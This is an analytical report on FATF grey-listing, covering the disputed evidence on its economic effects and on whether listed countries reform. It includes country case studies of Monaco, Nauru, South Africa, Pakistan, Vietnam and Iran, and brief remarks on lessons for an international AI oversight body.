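Governments work hard to avoid being listed, which is strange if listing causes little financial harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with the idea of a "rational myth", which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in 1977. Organisations often adopt procedures because they look modern and systematic. People then assume the procedures work, and few check.

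The FATF's process looks as if it should have consequences. Experts follow a method nearly 200 pages long, visit the country and publish ratings, and the richest states endorse the result. Ministers conclude that banks must be paying attention, so they hire consultants and pass laws. Other governments see this and take it as evidence that the threat is real. In an earlier study, a German finance ministry official who had said the lists caused financial harm replied "It's simply believed" when Nance asked for an example.

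The political scientist Jeff Colgan has made a similar argument about OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. He found that OPEC could not control world oil prices, but governments treated it as if it could, which gave its members influence.

A myth of this kind can survive a government's own experience of being listed, because it is hard to tell whether the list made money leave. Investment rises and falls by several per cent of GDP for many reasons, so a finance minister could easily blame the list for an ordinary bad year. Officials who want reform also have little reason to correct colleagues who fear the consequences of delay.

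Governments might also have good reasons to be afraid that these statistics don't capture. The countries with the most to lose have the strongest incentive to reform before the FATF lists them, so the listed countries may be those with the least to lose, and their losses would understate the threat to others. Governments may also worry more about the United States, which can cut off a foreign bank on its own, than about banks in general. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that fear of powerful states could explain some of the compliance.

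The rational-myth account also predicts shallow reform. If a government wants only to look compliant, it will pass the laws and neglect enforcement, and banks will write policies without changing what they do. How the banks behaved in the experiments fits this prediction. But shallow reform would also be a sensible response to a real penalty if the FATF lifted the penalty once the laws were in place, so the quality of reform alone can't show whether the threat was real.

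### Comparing the conflicting studies

The studies that found losses differ from the sceptical ones in several ways, and some of the differences matter more than others.

| Study | Period | Listed countries | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 2010–2015 | 10 | Stock of bank liabilities, quarterly | Fall of about 14.5% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, full sample | 2010–2015 | 47 | Stock of bank liabilities, quarterly | Fall of about 3%, not significant |
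| Kida and Paetzold | 2000–2017 | 28 | Capital inflows, quarterly | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 2000–2024 | 45 | Capital and banking inflows, quarterly | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The period explains little. All four analyses include the listings of 2010 to 2015, and the first two cover exactly the same years.

The choice of countries probably explains more. Lagarda and Verastegui's largest estimate came from the small part of their data with every control, and Morse's loss appeared in the small part of hers with no gaps. Countries with complete statistics may have more foreign investment and therefore more to lose, or the missing data may have produced both results. This problem weakens Lagarda and Verastegui's case less than Morse's because they have other evidence that does not depend on the small sample, particularly the sudden drop at the listing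 date.

The studies also measure different things. Bank liabilities are a stock, the total that banks owe at one moment, while capital inflows are a flow, the money that arrives during a quarter. Suppose a country has an annual GDP of $100 billion and cross-border bank liabilities of $20 billion. If inflows drop by 1.4% of quarterly GDP, the country receives $350 million less that quarter. Even if all of that money would have gone to banks, their liabilities would be only 1.75% lower than otherwise. After three such quarters the gap would be about 5%, still inside the confidence interval for all 47 countries, but after two years it would be 14%, well outside the interval.

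The sceptics' regressions could therefore fail to detect a real but fairly small loss that lasted less than a year. They could also fail to detect the fall in the number of payments that grey-listed countries received through the SWIFT network. If foreign banks rejected many small payments, the number of payments would fall noticeably, but the total owed to banks would hardly change.

Yearly data make short losses even harder to see. A drop of 1.4% of quarterly GDP that lasts one quarter is only 0.35% of annual GDP. Case-Ruchala and Nance used yearly figures for portfolio investment, direct investment and aid. Their portfolio data record what investors held at the end of the year, so the data would not show money that left after a February listing and returned by December. They reply that most countries stay listed for several years, long enough for a serious loss to appear. That is a good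 argument against a lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a brief one.

Investors leaving before the listing matter less than one might expect. The newer method measures change from just before the listing, so it misses those who left earlier, after the bad evaluation. Kida and Paetzold count some of these early departures, which could make their estimate larger. But Lagarda and Verastegui also leave out gradual early departures when they estimate the effect at the listing date, and they still find a drop.

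One of Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviewees suggested that listing deters new investment without driving out existing investment. In that case, liabilities would stop growing rather than fall. The researchers looked for such a slowdown in graphs of each country's liabilities and portfolio investment and found no clear pattern, though a slowdown of 1% or 2% would be hard to see in a graph.

The results are most consistent with listing causing a modest, short-lived fall in inflows for some countries and little or no fall for others. A loss as large as Morse's estimate looks unlikely for the average listed country. But the evidence doesn't show that listing has no effect, because the tests could not have detected a small one.

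The findings on foreign direct investment are harder to reconcile. Kida and Paetzold found that it fell by 3% of quarterly GDP, while Case-Ruchala and Nance found no change. Yearly data could hide a brief interruption, but companies usually plan factories over several years, so it is not obvious why they would stop investing for a quarter or two and then resume. The slower fall in SWIFT payments is also hard to explain. The most direct way to resolve the disagreement would be to apply the competing methods to the same countries and the same measure of financial flows, which none of these studies did.

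Morse has since worked on the question with her critics, Case-Ruchala and Nance. Her curriculum vitae (Morse 2024) lists their joint 2023 conference paper, "Where, When, and Why? An Examination of the Financial Consequences of Blacklisting". The three also have a working paper on how listing affects banks' decisions, "Signal, Noise, or Something in Between". Both titles suggest they are now asking which countries lose money, and under what conditions. Morse's other main finding, that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, does not depend on the disputed estimate, and Case-Ruchala and Nance do not challenge it.

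## Whether listed countries reform, and whether reform reduces laundering

A list could change what governments do even if it cost them little money. There is fairly good evidence that listed governments pass laws. There is much less evidence that they enforce them, and almost none on whether money laundering falls as a result.

### Laws against terrorist financing

In the best-known test of whether listed countries reform, Julia Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing (*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*).

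A law of this kind is convenient to study because researchers can date it. It is also a high priority for the FATF, which treats six of its forty Recommendations as building blocks. These cover the criminalization of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. A country with a large enough financial sector enters the listing process if it gets poor ratings on at least three of the six.

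Political scientists usually use a duration model to study when countries pass a law. For each year, the researcher calculates what share of the countries still without the law pass it. In a made-up example, 40 listed countries and 80 unlisted ones lack the law in January, and ten in each group pass it by December. The rate is 25% for listed countries and 12.5% for unlisted ones, so listed countries pass the law at twice the rate. The researcher then removes the 20 countries that passed it and repeats the comparison for the following year.

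The measured effect of listing depends on which countries are in the unlisted group. Ideally, it would contain only countries whose evaluations were as bad as those of the listed countries. Even then, some unlisted countries would pass laws because they feared being listed, so the comparison would understate the effect of listing. "Significantly" in Morse's finding means that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the effect could be small or large.

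One would also expect this result because the FATF normally asks a country without an adequate law against terrorist financing to adopt one as part of its action plan. Morse was therefore partly measuring whether governments follow their plans, which is still worth knowing because nothing obliges them to.

The finding doesn't show why listed countries comply. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* reports that businesses and civil society groups in some countries have used the threat of economic damage to press their governments to act, and that governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws.

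### How long countries stay on the list

The FATF's own evidence that listing works is mostly a count of the countries that have left the lists. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF (2022) wrote that it had publicly identified over 80 jurisdictions, over 60 of which had made the necessary changes and left the process. The share is also about three-quarters in the later tally that SAMIFIN reproduces.

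Africa has a similar record. Juliet Ibekaku-Nwagwu, who chairs the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's anti-corruption committee, found in *FATF February 2026 Plenary* (2026) that the FATF had grey-listed 22 of the continent's 54 states in the fourth round of evaluations and that 14 of them had left the list by February 2026. Four more left in June and October, according to Finanssivalvonta, bringing the total to 18. Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan remain listed.

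The table shows ten of the African countries that have left the grey list. The dates come from Ibekaku-Nwagwu's article, the FATF's June 2026 grey-list statement and, for the two October 2026 removals, Finanssivalvonta.

| Country | Joined the list | Left the list | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years |
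| Uganda | February 2020 | February 2024 | 4 years |
| Mali | October 2021 | June 2025 | 3 years 8 months |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years |
| Morocco | February 2021 | February 2023 | 2 years |
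| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 1 year 8 months |

Countries that have left the grey list spent just under three years on it on average, close to the three years that Ibekaku-Nwagwu gives. That average excludes countries still on the list. Of the 18 countries on it after October 2026, four had been there for more than five years: Haiti, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen. A government joining the list today should therefore expect to stay about three years if things go reasonably well, with some chance of a much longer stay.

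Some countries keep to their timetables. The FATF said that Algeria and Namibia had completed their plans within the agreed time. But by June 2026, every deadline had expired for Cameroon, Haiti, South Sudan and Vietnam.

### Why the number of removals is weak evidence

The FATF both sets the tasks and judges whether a country has done them, and a country has no other way off the list. Given enough time, one would expect any process that keeps countries listed until they pass to remove most of them.

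The FATF does check countries before removing them. Its members have to agree on each removal, assessors have to visit, and in June 2026 it criticised South Sudan for "limited progress" after five years. The number of removals would be stronger evidence of reform if an outside body checked a sample of them.

Even if every removal were deserved, some of the countries might have reformed anyway. Suppose ten governments receive equally bad reports. Three fix the main problems during the year they have before the FATF decides on listing, and so avoid the list. The FATF lists the other seven, and five of those reform over the next three years. If four of the five already had bills before parliament, listing accounts for only one reform, not five.

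The count could also understate the FATF's influence. In the same example, the three governments that acted quickly may have done so because they feared being listed, but the figures leave them out. The bias could go in either direction, because the one-year grace period keeps the fastest reformers from being listed and the requirement that ministers promise to cooperate keeps the most defiant governments off the grey list.

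The FATF's rules would allow a much more informative test than counting removals from the list. A country qualifies for review if it gets one of the two lower grades on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or the lowest grade on six or more of the 11 outcomes. A country with 20 low grades probably differs very little from one with 19, so a researcher could compare what countries just above and just below these limits did over several years. The test would be imperfect because the limits are public and a government close to one of them will argue hard over a single grade.

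Some countries, such as Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal, have also returned to the grey list after being removed. Their reforms may have lapsed, but the FATF raised its demands when it began to rate effectiveness, so a country could have kept every promise it made in 2010 and still failed the newer evaluation.

### The gap between laws and results

The FATF first published results for the whole network in its 2022 report, which covered the 120 jurisdictions evaluated by the end of 2021. The percentages below are the share of ratings in the top two of the four grades.

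| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

Trager and colleagues cite the 76%, up from 36% in 2012, in support of an AI regime modelled on the FATF, but the figure is almost entirely a measure of whether countries have adopted rules. The FATF describes it as the share of countries that have satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, but its chart shows average ratings. The average country therefore probably satisfied about 30 of the 40 Recommendations, and only two or three of the eleven outcomes. Part of the rise since 2012 may also come from a change of method between two rounds of evaluation.

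Results were worst in the areas that depend on private firms and their supervisors. Only 3% of countries had a good rating for prevention in the private sector, and 10% for supervision. Most countries rarely investigated or prosecuted laundering, particularly in complex or cross-border cases, and authorities recovered "only a tiny fraction" of the proceeds of crime.

Some of the gap between laws and results arises because the table compares recent laws with older results. A country that passes a missing law can ask for a better grade on technical compliance, and the FATF used these updated grades where it had them. The effectiveness grades date from the original evaluation, which might have been seven years old.

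The FATF's figures on risk assessment show how much the timing of grades can affect the gap between compliance and effectiveness. Governments are supposed to study where their country is exposed to laundering and direct their efforts there. About 51% of countries met the Recommendation on this when they were evaluated, and later updates raised the share to 75%. On the matching outcome, whether the authorities understand the risks and act on them, 82% of FATF members and 19% of other countries did well, or about 34% of all 120 countries. The gap was therefore roughly 17 percentage points at the time of evaluation, but it rises to about 41 points if the updated compliance grades are used.

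The updates also show that countries improve their laws without being listed. FATF members' compliance with the risk Recommendation rose from 76% to 90% after their evaluations, although the FATF seldom lists its own members. Ordinary peer review and follow-up probably caused most of that rise. This is one of the more encouraging findings for anyone designing an AI body, because peer review is much easier to agree on than a public list.

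Evaluations also encourage last-minute work. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and for more than half of the countries it was their first. A government that finishes its assessment a few months before the visit has had little time to act on the findings.

### The charge of superficial compliance

Critics such as the legal scholar Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri argue that listing produces superficial compliance, especially in developing countries. They say governments under pressure copy the laws, set up the offices and report the activity required of them, while criminals carry on much as before. The FATF accepts part of this criticism. In its 2022 report, it complained that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to adopting laws and did not focus on results.

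Nigeria illustrates the problem with judging reform by the number of investigations and prosecutions. *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework*, a Lancaster University policy brief, found that these had not led to a corresponding number of convictions, and that courts decided such cases inconsistently.

The action plans also concentrate on the earlier stages. After October 2026, sixteen grey-listed countries still had reforms to complete, while Syria and Yemen were only waiting for a visit. In the June statement, eleven of the sixteen plans call for more investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. None explicitly calls for convictions, although Lebanon's mentions court rulings and Iraq's includes a review of sentencing. Seven plans cover the seizure or recovery of criminal assets, but no plan requires a country to show that laundering has fallen.

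A more sympathetic explanation for weak results is that the government cannot afford better ones. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that officials in poor countries often have to put food, health care, shelter and basic security first. Ibekaku-Nwagwu also attributes many of the failures to a lack of resources and capacity rather than unwillingness. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is pretending to reform or has too few investigators, and the two cases need different treatment.

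The FATF's main reply is its fifth round of evaluations, which it says places "greater emphasis on countries' results". Ibekaku-Nwagwu expects ratings to depend increasingly on how well a country's system works in practice, and notes that modern laws have not protected African countries from being listed.

It will take several years to find out whether the new round changes anything. The first seven countries evaluated are all FATF members, and members did far better than other countries in the previous round. Türkiye is the only one of the seven that has been on the grey list, so its report will be an early indication of how well a formerly listed country performs under the stricter method.

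Ronald Pol, a researcher and frequent critic of anti-laundering policy, argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that the FATF measures the wrong things, labeling activities and outputs as outcomes. If a country goes from ten laundering prosecutions a year to twenty, its police may have become better at catching launderers, or there may be twice as many launderers to catch. The assessors will probably count the increase as progress either way. In *Anti-money laundering ratings*, Pol added that the official ratings, as the FATF presents them, give policymakers surprisingly little useful information.

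If Pol is right, giving results more weight in the fifth round of FATF evaluations will improve enforcement without showing whether enforcement reduces laundering. That would still be better than counting the laws countries pass.

### Looking for a measure of laundering

Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money is laundered. The usual estimate is 2–5% of world GDP, or $2.2–5.5 trillion a year if GDP is about $110 trillion. If laundering fell by a third, the total could easily still be within that range.

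This estimate is too rough to show whether laundering has kept pace with the economy or declined, but critics have used it to argue that the system has failed. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury 2026), a review in the IMF's magazine, describes the argument in journalist Oliver Bullough's book *Everybody Loves Our Dollars* that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced laundering. Bullough reasons that laundering's share of world GDP is about what it was, so criminal finance must have grown with the economy.

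Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates criminal funds at about $3 trillion a year, of which the authorities intercept about $3 billion, or 0.1%. By his figures, banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. He describes this comparison as "applying a broad brush".

The 0.1% figure measures only seizures. It leaves out any crime that anti-laundering rules deter and any help they give police in finding criminals. If every dollar of criminal income did a dollar's worth of harm, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of that income to cover Pol's $300 billion. Nobody knows how much they prevent, or whether they prevent any.

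Pol regards this ignorance as a failure in itself. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), he notes that the system was originally meant to reduce serious crime and the harm it does, but after thirty years still had no specific, measurable objectives for either. The Florence School of Banking and Finance points out that without reliable data on laundering or the crimes behind it, enforcement concentrates on penalising private firms for breaking the rules. A bank can be fined for missing paperwork even if no criminal used the bank.

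Others see the lack of a measure as a reason for reform and better data. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the system complicated and expensive and say that it "seems far from effective", though they acknowledge that its efficacy is hard to measure. They propose eight principles for improving it. Marcus Pleyer, the FATF's president at the time of the 2022 report, promised better data collection but maintained that the FATF was making a positive difference. Launderers hide what they do, so any system would struggle to count them. Defenders can fairly point this out, but the same could be said in defence of a system that achieved nothing.

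Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that suspicious kinds of trade fell after FATF evaluations. This is probably the best indirect evidence that stronger policies disrupt laundering, though some launderers may have switched to other methods.

Terrorist attacks are easier to count than laundered dollars. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes a doctoral study that compared FATF listings with the number of attacks in each country and the resulting deaths and injuries. Terrorism was still rising three years after a listing. The author calls the findings preliminary and does not reject the FATF's process. The result is no evidence that listing works, but it is only weak evidence that listing fails, because the FATF is more likely to list a country with a serious terrorist threat, and wars affect attacks far more than banking rules do.

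### From adopting rules to reducing harm

A country can adopt a rule without enforcing it effectively or reducing harm, and company ownership is a good example. Criminals often hide money in shell companies, so the FATF wants the authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company. In 2022, about 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for this, but only 9% were substantially effective in applying them. There is no worldwide figure for how much these laws have reduced criminals' use of shell companies.

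A body that rated countries on AI would face the same three questions. A government might pass a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful models, and an assessor could confirm that quickly. To judge enforcement, the assessor would need to know whether the regulator's staff understood the applications, whether they ever refused one, and what happened to a company that trained a model without a licence. Even a regulator that did all this well might license models that later caused serious harm.

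Outsiders can sometimes test enforcement directly. When researchers emailed thousands of firms to ask for anonymous companies, they learned how the firms behaved without relying on what governments told an assessor. An AI body could similarly have testers try to rent large amounts of computing power under a false identity.

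## What happened in individual listed countries

The order of events in a country can sometimes show why its government reformed, which an average across dozens of countries can't do. If a government ignores a problem for years and then acts weeks before an FATF deadline, the FATF probably influenced the decision.

The six countries below stood to lose very different things from being listed. Monaco's economy depends largely on wealthy foreigners. Nauru sold licences to banks that existed only on paper. South Africa and Vietnam have large trading economies, Pakistan was short of dollars, and American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most foreign banks.

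### Monaco

Monaco has about 39,000 residents, most of whom pay no personal income tax there. MONEYVAL, the FATF's regional body in Europe, adopted a critical evaluation of Monaco in December 2022. The government set up a new financial intelligence and supervisory authority the following year and passed a series of laws, but the FATF still put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024.

By then the laws mattered less than how Monaco used them. Monaco had a poor understanding of money from income tax fraud committed abroad. An Italian, for example, could hide earnings from the Italian tax office in a Monaco bank, and Monaco's authorities had little reason of their own to look for the fraud. Monaco also rarely asked other countries to trace or seize criminal assets, and its penalties for banks and launderers were weak.

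Monaco made its reforms fairly quickly. In October 2025, it had three items left on its FATF plan: tougher sanctions for firms that broke the rules, faster reports of suspicious transactions, and effective penalties for money laundering. Eight months later, the FATF judged all three substantially complete. It credited Monaco with adding investigating judges and prosecutors, fully staffing its financial intelligence unit, and seizing more suspect property. Monaco left the list on 30 October 2026, after two years and four months.

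Monaco has left the FATF grey list, but it is still on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries, and only a formal decision by the European Commission can remove it (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Its customers therefore still face extra checks in Europe.

The economic damage from Monaco's listing is hard to measure. France's balance-of-payments statistics include Monaco, so studies that compare capital flows between countries can't isolate a loss in Monaco. Most banks there belong to foreign groups, and the most likely damage is that parent groups in Paris, Geneva or Milan would turn away some clients or move them to another branch. This would not show up as a lost correspondent account.

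Monaco acted quickly, as one would expect of a government afraid for its financial sector. But it also had money to hire prosecutors and few institutions to reorganise, so meeting the requirements for removal was easier for Monaco than for almost any other country on the list.

### Nauru

Nauru also depended on foreign money, but only a narrow and disreputable kind. A Pacific island of roughly 10,000 people, it had mined most of its phosphate by the 1990s and turned to selling bank licences. It registered about 400 shell banks, which had no staff or offices there. In 1999 a deputy chairman of Russia's central bank claimed that $70 billion of Russian money had passed through banks registered in Nauru in one year, but nobody has verified that figure.

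In late 1999, several large banks, including the Bank of New York and Deutsche Bank, stopped dollar transfers involving Nauru. The FATF named Nauru on its first list of non-cooperative countries in June 2000. Nauru had already lost some of its access to dollars by then, so the list may not have caused everything that followed.

A year later, the FATF threatened countermeasures from 30 September 2001 unless Nauru passed significant legislation. Parliament passed an anti-laundering act in August, but the FATF considered the act inadequate and called for countermeasures in December. Nauru was the first listed country to face them, and its shell banks stayed open.

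In December 2002 the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", using a power that Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The designation allowed the Treasury to bar American banks from holding accounts for banks in Nauru, which it proposed to do in April 2003. By then, Nauru had agreed to shut the shell banks and stop selling passports. The Treasury never made the ban final. The FATF withdrew its countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list in October 2005.

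The dates suggest that the FATF's deadline led Nauru to pass a law, but that the American threat did more to close its shell banks. Nauru kept the banks for two and a half years after being listed and gave them up within months of the Treasury's designation. That fits Drezner's argument about powerful states better than it fits market enforcement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the FATF's countermeasures had been in place for a year by then and may have been starting to hurt. Australia had also begun paying Nauru in September 2001 to hold asylum seekers, which made the licence fees easier to give up and Australia's good opinion more valuable.

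### South Africa

South Africa had much more to lose than either of these small states, and it had its own reasons to reform. Under President Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018, politicians and businessmen looted state companies on a huge scale, and the agencies that should have prosecuted them deteriorated. The FATF's evaluation, adopted in June 2021, found a sound financial sector but too few investigations of serious money laundering and almost none of terrorist financing.

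South Africa had until late 2022 to fix the worst faults. In December, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed two acts that amended half a dozen laws, including those on company ownership and terrorist financing. Little legislation had passed in the previous eighteen months, so the late rush is fairly good evidence that the threat of listing affected Parliament. The acts came too late to prevent the listing, and the FATF (2023) added South Africa and Nigeria to the grey list on 24 February.

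South Africa's action plan had eight parts, and most required results. The country had to show a sustained increase in complex money laundering cases, in requests to other countries for evidence, and in the police's use of financial intelligence. It also had to identify and seize the proceeds of more kinds of crime, give the authorities prompt access to the names of companies' real owners, and supervise lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial firms according to their risk.

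By February 2025, South Africa had completed 20 of its 22 tasks. The remaining two concerned investigations and prosecutions, one of complex money laundering and the other of terrorist financing. It completed them by June, and the FATF removed it from the grey list on 24 October 2025, two years and eight months after listing it.

Before the listing, the consultancy Intellidex forecast that it would cost South Africa from under 1% to 3% of GDP, depending largely on how quickly the government responded. No clear loss of that size followed, but one would have been hard to detect. In 2023 South Africa had its worst year of power cuts. That May, the American ambassador accused it of supplying arms to Russia, and the rand fell to a record low. The economy grew by less than 1% that year. Comparing the year before the listing with the year after would measure the effects of all these events together.

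Banks and business groups lobbied hard for reform, as Morse's theory predicts, but so did South Africans who wanted to repair the damage of the Zuma years. The Treasury could also use an external deadline to get bills it already wanted through Parliament. The listing probably affected the timing of South Africa's reforms more than whether they happened.

### Pakistan and its disputed losses

Pakistan's government saw its listing as political from the start. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed adding Pakistan to the grey list over terrorist financing, a month after President Trump suspended most American security aid to the country. Reuters and other news organisations reported that China and Saudi Arabia at first objected, then dropped their objections. The listing took effect that June.

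India, Pakistan's rival and an FATF member, campaigned openly to keep Pakistan on the grey list. In July 2021 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on the list because of Indian efforts. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that this proved its complaint about India's role in the FATF. The remark shows that India wanted Pakistan listed, but it does not show that the weaknesses the FATF identified were invented. Pakistan had repeatedly detained and released Hafiz Saeed, whose organisation India and the United States blamed for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and he still ran charities that raised money in public.

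Pakistan's 2018 action plan had 27 items, mostly about terrorist financing. By October 2019, after every deadline had passed, Pakistan had largely completed only five. The FATF gave it four more months and warned that it might otherwise call on other countries to tell their banks to pay special attention to business with Pakistan, which would be a step towards the black list.

Progress then became much faster, in one of the closest links between a warning and reform in the history of the lists. Pakistan had completed 14 items by February 2020, 21 by October and 26 by June 2021. A court convicted Saeed of terrorist financing on 12 February 2020, a few days before an FATF plenary. In September 2020, the government pushed three FATF-related bills through a joint sitting of parliament after the opposition-controlled Senate had rejected two of them.

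In June 2021 the FATF added a second plan with seven more items, this time on money laundering. Pakistan completed both plans, and assessors visited in late August and early September 2022. The FATF removed the country from the grey list on 21 October, after four years and four months.

Two figures for Pakistan's losses circulate widely. Shah Mahmood Qureshi, then foreign minister, said in April 2019 that staying on the grey list could cost $10 billion a year. Naafey Sardar's *Bearing the Cost of Global Politics* (2021), published by the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab, estimated that grey-listing had reduced Pakistan's GDP by a total of $38 billion between 2008 and 2019.

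Qureshi gave no calculation for the $10 billion loss. Foreign direct investment in Pakistan was only about $2 billion a year at the time, so most of the loss would have had to come from trade, loans or something else. As a rough check, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for emerging and developing economies is a fall in capital inflows of 2.5% of quarterly GDP. Pakistan's GDP was about $320 billion a year, or $80 billion a quarter, so its inflows would have fallen by $2 billion a quarter. Even if that lasted all year, the total would be $8 billion, and a fall in inflows is not the same as lost income.

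Sardar's $38 billion figure comes from a study, but it has three problems. One is that exports and direct investment, where one would most expect a listing to have an effect, account for only about a fifth of the estimated loss. The study's estimate includes a fall of about $4.5 billion in exports and $3.6 billion in direct investment, while lower spending by households and the government makes up about 58% of the total.

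The study also follows only Pakistan, whose listings coincided with shortages of foreign currency. These shortages led Pakistan to borrow $7.6 billion from the IMF in November 2008 and agree a $6 billion programme in July 2019. A government in that position devalues its currency, raises interest rates and cuts its budget, all of which reduce spending by households and the state. A regression on a single country can hardly separate the effect of these measures from that of an FATF decision made within a year of them.

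The first of the three periods that Sardar counts as grey-listing began in 2008 with a public warning about Pakistan, two years before today's grey list existed. It is unclear whether a warning has the same effect as a listing.

The listing may still have hurt Pakistan. Banks abroad asked more questions, and Pakistani importers complained of delays. But the country does not appear to have been cut off from foreign finance. It sold $2.5 billion of bonds to foreign investors in 2021, while it was on the list, and remittances from Pakistanis abroad rose from about $20 billion in the financial year before the listing to about $31 billion in the year to June 2022.

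Whatever the real loss, ministers used the large estimates to argue for unpopular laws, much as the idea of a "rational myth" predicts. They also had a more concrete worry about the IMF, which Pakistan could not easily do without. Its 2019 programme made progress on the FATF plan one of its benchmarks. US regulators had also shown that they could act without the FATF. In September 2017, nine months before the grey-listing, New York's financial regulator fined Pakistan's largest bank, Habib Bank, $225 million, and the bank gave up its New York branch.

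### Vietnam

Vietnam had met an earlier FATF demand for reform, and FATF records show that it was released from monitoring in February 2014, along with Bangladesh and Antigua and Barbuda. A new evaluation in 2022 found serious weaknesses, and the FATF added Vietnam to the grey list in June 2023.

Vietnam's government seemed to take the listing seriously. It promised the FATF 17 actions over two years, Nguyen reported in the Saigon Times article *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list*. That October, Deputy Prime Minister Le Minh Khai called for "drastic measures" to leave the list within two years, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*.

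All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025. It still lacked good information on who really owned companies, effective supervision of banks and other firms, and enough money laundering investigations. Unlike Monaco and South Africa, it also had incomplete laws. Even after the assessors had raised three of its ratings, FATF's *Vietnam's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2024) gave Vietnam one of the two lowest grades on 24 of the 40 Recommendations, above the limit of 20 that triggers a review.

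Vietnam's action plan moved slowly. The FATF listed ten unfinished items in October 2025 and ten again in June 2026, in nearly the same words. The only difference was that the first item no longer mentioned coordination between Vietnamese agencies. The FATF's closing comment changed more. In 2025 it noted "continued progress" and encouraged Vietnam to carry on, but in 2026 it left out the praise and said it "strongly urges" Vietnam to act.

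Vietnam responded within a week with a new national plan, which Deputy Prime Minister Nguyễn Văn Thắng signed on 26 June, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Kế hoạch hành động thực hiện cam kết* (2026). Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering terrorist financing* (2026) describes the plan's aim as leaving the list "while safeguarding national interests". In July the government revised its rules on company ownership and customer checks, as Vietnam News' *Việt Nam introduces special policies to strengthen anti-money laundering framework* (2026) reports. The FATF was not satisfied, and in October 2026 it warned Vietnam of "next steps" after February.

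Other countries have received the same warning with different results. In February 2023 the FATF told Barbados and the Cayman Islands, which both have large offshore financial sectors, to make significant progress by June or it would consider next steps. Cayman left the list that October and Barbados the following February. Myanmar let its plan expire in September 2021 with most of the work undone, and the FATF put it on the black list thirteen months later. Vietnam was already seventeen months overdue when it received its warning, so the FATF has given it more time than it gave Myanmar.

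Economic damage from the listing is hard to find. By the government's count, foreign companies invested about $22 billion in Vietnam in 2022, the last full year before the listing, and about $25 billion in 2024. The index company FTSE Russell has since upgraded Vietnam's stock market. Investors quoted in Vietnam Investment Review's *Implementation key to Vietnam’s post-upgrade capital inflows* (2026) expected the amount of foreign money that stays to depend on institutional confidence and the supply of good stocks. Manufacturers that had moved factories from China to Vietnam to avoid American tariffs were unlikely to leave because of weak rules on suspicious transactions. Investment might have grown faster without the listing, but these figures would give a minister little reason for alarm.

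*Việt Nam vẫn bị giữ lại trong danh sách "xám FATF"* (2026) asks whether Vietnam remains on the grey list because of weak administration, institutional obstacles or powerful people's wish to hide their wealth. The commentary, by Đặng Xuân Vỹ, appeared on the website of Việt Tân, an exile opposition party that Vietnam bans. A working register of companies' real owners could expose officials who hold property through relatives or foreign companies, but Đặng concedes that there isn't enough evidence of deliberate obstruction. Vietnam has punished many senior officials for corruption, but Đặng argues that punishing those who have fallen from favour is different from checking the wealth of those in power.

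Vietnam can sometimes satisfy a foreign list quickly. The EU put it on its separate tax blacklist in February 2026 over technical rules on sharing tax information (Massmann, 2026, *Viet Nam 2026 a clear constructive roadmap to restore EU tax compliance*) and removed it that October (Vietnam News, 2026, *Việt Nam welcomes removal from EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions*). Improving how one ministry answers foreign tax offices is much easier than changing how police, prosecutors, banks and company registrars work, so the faster response may reflect the size of the task more than the strength of the threat.

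### Iran

Foreign banks mattered a great deal to Iran, but the FATF could not bring them back. It had called for countermeasures against Iran since 2009 and suspended them in June 2016, after the nuclear deal with six world powers had lifted many sanctions. In return, Iran promised to carry out an action plan by January 2018.

Iran gained less from the suspension than it had hoped. Large European banks mostly stayed away because remaining American sanctions, and the memory of the fine on BNP Paribas, made business with Iran too risky. President Hassan Rouhani's government still argued that Iran needed the reforms, since even banks in friendly countries wanted them. Its opponents replied that financial transparency would expose the channels Iran used to evade sanctions and to support groups such as Hezbollah.

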